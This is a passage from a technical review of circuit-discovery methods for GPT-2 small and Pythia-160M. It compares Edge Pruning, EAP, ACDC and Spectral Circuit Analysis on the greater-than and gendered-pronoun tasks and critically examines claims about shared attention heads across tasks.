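
It starts at 1 and falls to 0, and it falls quickly if the ranking is good. On GP, it fell to about 0.2 with 5 to 15 heads when EAP-IG was used to rank them. By this measure, a few heads account for most of what attention contributes to GPT-2 small's choice of pronoun. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of patching. In some places they put corrupted activations into a normal run, which tests whether the heads are needed, but in their formal definition they put normal activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether the heads are enough.

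### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC judges each edge against the edges that happen to remain at that moment, and EAP ignores whether other edges are present at all. Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced, adjusts all the edges together. It gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1, and component i receives the input

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) y′ⱼ],

where yⱼ is the normal output of an earlier component j, y′ⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and the sum includes the embedding. Haider and colleagues later used the same kind of mixture for whole components. With a mask for every edge, L9H1 can pass its normal output to MLP 9 and its corrupted output to MLP 11. A single shared residual stream can't do this, because every later component reads the same sum. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore keep a list of all the earlier outputs and add them up separately for each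 component.

As in Haider and colleagues' method, training changes only the masks, which end up as 0 or 1. It minimises the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, plus a penalty for keeping more edges than a target allows:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Here s is the share of edges removed so far, and t is the target share, which rises during training. Training also adjusts the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to keep pushing s toward t. The method had trouble reaching very small circuits with masks on edges alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each component that can switch off all of that component's outgoing edges at once. A run on GPT-2 small took about 45 minutes.

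On the greater-than task, Edge Pruning found considerably more faithful circuits than ACDC and EAP did, especially when only a small share of the edges remained. Its circuits also had higher probability differences. On the gendered-pronoun task, the methods performed similarly in larger circuits, and Edge Pruning was slightly better in small ones.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GP is easy for the simpler methods because the model only has to choose between "he" and "she". Judging edges one at a time might then be good enough. For GT, the circuit has to reproduce a pattern across a hundred possible years, and many edges may each shape part of it.

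This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it separately. They offer another reason for a similar result on IOI, where Edge Pruning had a clear lead with 30 sentence templates but little or none in larger circuits with one template. The researchers also scored the tasks differently, measuring KL divergence over only the hundred two-digit tokens for GT and over the whole vocabulary for GP. Searching for a GT circuit that only has to choose between two years, one before the start year and one after, would show whether the size of the output space matters. If it does, most of Edge Pruning's lead should disappear.

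Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning's greater-than circuits were more faithful than ACDC's but matched the components Hanna and colleagues had found by hand slightly less well. They argue that researchers should judge circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap, since a search by hand also tests one change at a time and may miss the best set of components. But a circuit can reproduce the model's output by a different route from the one the model normally takes, as they acknowledge, so high faithfulness doesn't settle which of two circuits is right.

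### Several circuits for one task

Repeated searches can find different circuits for the same task, which suggests that a task may have more than one. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times with different random seeds, aiming to remove 99% of the edges for GT and 97% for GP. The circuits were very consistent in size and faithfulness but less consistent in which edges they contained. For most of the 66 pairs of circuits, the shared edges made up 50% to 70% of the pair's combined edges.

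For two circuits of equal size, this means they share between two thirds and about four fifths of their edges. Two random GT circuits of about 330 edges each would share only about three, so the searches are clearly finding something real about the model. But one could swap up to a third of a circuit's edges for others and lose hardly any faithfulness.

Redundancy in the model is a likely reason. Several heads bring the start year to the last position in GT, and a small circuit may need only some of them. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant, and leave open how to define a circuit in that case. One option would be to report how often each edge appears across many runs. The model is more likely to depend on an edge that appears in all 12 circuits than on one that appears in five.

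Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether edges matter as much in the model as in the circuit. For one circuit per task, they removed each edge in turn, first from the full model and then from the circuit. Edges that were important to the model were always important to the circuit, and the two effects rose together almost in a straight line. Removing some edges had a small effect on the circuit but none on the full model. The full model may have backups for these edges, and the search may have pruned those backups from the circuit. A circuit is therefore more fragile than the model it came from, and Bhaskar and colleagues advise checking any finding about a circuit on the full model.

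The smallest circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues published show how much performance is lost when the search removes too many edges. The GT circuit has about 75 edges, close to the 68 that ACDC kept. Its probability difference was 0.44, with a KL divergence of 0.40 from the full model. The GP circuit has about 70 edges and an average logit difference of 0.97, so the expected pronoun was typically about 2.6 times as likely as the other. Yet the expected pronoun was the circuit's top prediction on only 55% of the prompts, and its top prediction matched the full model's on only 64%. The circuit can choose any token, so 50% isn't chance level. The team chose these circuits because larger ones are too dense to draw, so the easiest diagrams to read show circuits that do the tasks rather badly.

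*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found that faithfulness scores are sensitive to the details of the test. A ranking of search methods is therefore most reliable when one team scores all the circuits in the same way, as Bhaskar and colleagues did.

### Directions within a head

All these methods treat a head as a single unit, or at most divide it into queries, keys and values. *Beyond Components*, by Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, goes further. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to a component's trained weights and then learns a mask over the resulting parts. SVD writes a matrix W as a sum,

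W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each term responds to one direction in the input, v, and writes along one direction in the output, u. The number σ gives the strength of the term. Some terms may matter for the choice of pronoun while others in the same head don't.

A head could appear in the circuits for both GT and GP because it does the same thing in both, or because it carries a number along one direction and gender along another. We can't tell which from a list of heads, so overlap between the circuits doesn't by itself show that the tasks share a computation.

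### Sorting twelve tasks by their gradients

Zhang and colleagues built Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA) partly to make this kind of comparison. It also uses SVD, but applies it to gradients, which depend on the task, instead of to the weights, which are the same for every task. The search doesn't need corrupted prompts:

1. Take 100 prompts for a task and write five paraphrases of each. A GT paraphrase might be "The plan ran from the year 1760 until the year 17".
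2. For every paraphrase, compute how the task's loss would change with each weight in the heads and MLPs, and average the five results.
3. Within each layer, separately for attention and the MLP, find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients.
4. Score each head and each MLP matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its size, and multiply this by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way across prompts.

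SCA ranked heads about as well as the EAP methods on most of the twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. The gendered-pronoun task (GP) was one of three exceptions. SCA needed 20 to 40 heads to bring the recovery score down to 0.2, while EAP-IG needed 5 to 15. Zhang and colleagues think EAP-IG has an advantage on tasks that depend on a few specific edges. On the occupation prompts, SCA did better than all the EAP variants within the top ten heads.

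To compare two tasks, they take the directions that a unit uses for each and compute

overlap = ‖UₛᵀUₜ‖² / min(rₛ, rₜ),

where the columns of Uₛ and Uₜ are the two sets of directions and rₛ and rₜ are the numbers of directions in them. The overlap is 1 if one set contains the other and 0 if the two are at right angles.

The tasks fell into four groups, with IOI and a task about coloured objects in none of them. One group contained the year and price versions of GT, another contained three versions of subject–verb agreement, and a third contained two tasks about countries. The fourth contained GP, the occupation prompts and a task that Zhang and colleagues abbreviate as PP. They call this group "gendered coreference", and one of their captions expands PP as "Person-Pronoun". But according to their description of the data, the PP prompts call for a famous person's profession, as in "From an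 early age, Hegel aspired to become a", and involve no pronoun. In Pythia-160M, the other model they tested, GP and the occupation prompts stayed together, but PP was no longer grouped with them.

The grouping of years with prices agrees with Hanna and colleagues' finding that the year circuit also works on price prompts. However, most of the groups may have a simpler explanation. The gradient of a task's loss depends on which answers the loss compares. The answers are two-digit numbers for the year and price prompts, country names for both country tasks, and "he" or "she" for GP and the occupation prompts. Tasks with the same answers could have similar gradients even if the model arrived at those answers differently. PP is the only task that doesn't share its answers with the rest of its group, and it is also the one that moved.

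### Which units the tasks share

Zhang and colleagues next tested sets of units directly by restricting the residual stream to the directions that each set uses and measuring the "lift", or change in the logit difference in favour of the right answer. A dagger in the table marks lifts that differ from those of random sets of the same size by at least two standard deviations.

| Units | GT, years | GT, prices | Verb agreement | Country of a capital | Coloured objects | IOI | Occupation prompts | GP |
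|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine early heads | 0.99† | 0.86† | 1.79† | 1.47† | 1.34† | 0.86† | 4.51† | 1.82† |
| L9H1 and L10H7 | 0.32† | 0.40† | −0.02 | −0.13† | −0.30† | −0.50† | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Two agreement units | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.53† | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 2.20† | 0.95† |
| One country unit, apparently L8H11 | 0.09† | 0.08† | 0.00 | 0.40† | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.42† | 0.08† |
| 22 random units | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.78 | 0.12 | −0.56 | −1.63 | −0.61 |

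The paper isn't entirely clear about what a lift measures, because it sometimes describes the same results as ablations, which would remove the directions instead of keeping them. Comparing rows within a column is still informative.

The nine early heads, all in layers 0 to 2, helped on every task. They probably do general processing that most text needs, so their contribution to GT or GP is weak evidence about how the model handles numbers or gender. One of them, L0H1, is also among the early heads that process the start year in the manual GT circuit.

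L9H1 and L10H7 are the main units in the numeric set. L9H1 has the largest direct effect of any head in the manual circuit, which doesn't include L10H7. The two heads hardly affected GP or the occupation prompts, so there is no sign that GPT-2 small reuses this part of its number mechanism for gender.

In their text, Zhang and colleagues go further and state that the numeric heads had no notable effect on any of the other ten tasks, with every result within one standard deviation of the random sets. But their table marks significant negative lifts on four of those tasks: coloured objects, IOI, and both tasks about countries. The effect on IOI is larger than on either version of GT. The text and the table may come from different runs, but as published, only the claim about gender and agreement tasks is supported by both.

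The negative lifts might have a common cause. The two largest are on IOI and coloured objects, where the right answer is a name or colour that has already appeared in the prompt. A head that lowers the scores of earlier words would hurt performance on those tasks but help on GT, where repeating the start year is wrong. If L10H7 works like this, it helps with GT without comparing any numbers. One way to check would be to measure its effect on IOI prompts where the right name appears twice instead of once.

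The lift on GT is weak evidence of comparison for another reason. Zhang and colleagues note that a logit difference only approximates the GT task, and they compute it by comparing the year just after the start year with "01". If the table uses this version, a head could get a positive lift by favouring any year near the start year, including earlier ones.

They describe numeric comparison as the most compressed of the groups because two heads drive it. But the number two follows largely from their definition, which counts a unit as specialised only if its score is in the top 1% of all 168 units. About two units meet that threshold in any model. With all eight units in the numeric set, the lift rises to 0.51 for both years and prices, so the two heads account for roughly 60% to 80% of that lift.

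### Agreement units and pronouns

More surprisingly, the two agreement units, which help GPT-2 small choose between forms such as "is" and "are", also raised the score on GP by 0.95 and on the occupation prompts by 2.20. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model has no dedicated circuit for pronouns and instead combines parts that serve other purposes. The idea makes sense linguistically, since a pronoun has to agree with its subject much as a verb does. In both cases, the model has to carry a property of the subject to where it is needed.

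They add that the agreement units matter more for pronouns than for agreement itself, but this may only reflect the scale of the scores, since logit differences on the pronoun tasks seem to move more whatever the researchers change. The lift on the occupation prompts was about 4.2 times the lift on verb agreement. For the 22 random units, which mostly lowered the scores, the ratio was about 4.3. The corresponding ratios for GP are also close to each other, at 1.8 and 1.6.

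The evidence that pronouns have no circuit of their own is also weak. Zhang and colleagues base this claim on the labels of the ten most important units for each task, none of which belonged to a pronoun group. But the version of the analysis they use to test their thresholds allowed only numeric comparison and agreement as groups, so no unit could have received a pronoun label. With the default thresholds, that version labels 64 of the 168 units as numeric and 60 as agreement. Lowering the threshold for general-purpose units by 20% changed the labels of 36 units. The paper's table also lists two units in the agreement set, while an appendix lists four heads.

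SCA doesn't assign any head in layers 3 to 6 to a group or a single task, which conflicts with the circuits that other methods found. The route from a name to its pronoun runs through L4H3 and L6H0, and the manual GT circuit includes L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9. These heads may be important to so many tasks that they don't get a specific label, or their gradients may be too weak for SCA to pick out. In either case, a missing label isn't good evidence that a head plays no part.

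L8H11 may be the clearest example of a unit shared by GT and the gender tasks. In the manual circuit, it is one of the heads that bring the start year to MLP 8. Here it mainly helps with countries, but it also has a moderate effect on the occupation prompts and small effects on GT and GP. Zhang and colleagues call it a reader of attributes, such as a capital's country. A simpler possibility is that it moves information from the most informative word in the prompt to the last position, whether that word is "41", "nurse" or "Dave". If so, its directions would show whether it moves information from all three in the same way.

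Many of these results differ in Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. Years and prices still form a group, but the numeric units include several heads and an MLP matrix that also appears to help with verb agreement. The general-purpose heads are in layers 9 and 10 instead of layers 0 to 2, and their lifts are mostly no clearer than those of random sets. The agreement units lowered the scores on GP and the occupation prompts by 0.72 and 1.64, the opposite of their effect in GPT-2 small, but neither result is statistically significant.

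On GT, the recovery scores for Pythia-160M were too unstable to rank the methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a small gap between the normal and corrupted scores, which makes the ratio erratic. But Dahiya and Blondin's patching results show that a Pythia model of the same size depends on the start year. The small gap could come from the 01 prompt, which makes almost every year valid, or from patching the heads but not the MLPs.
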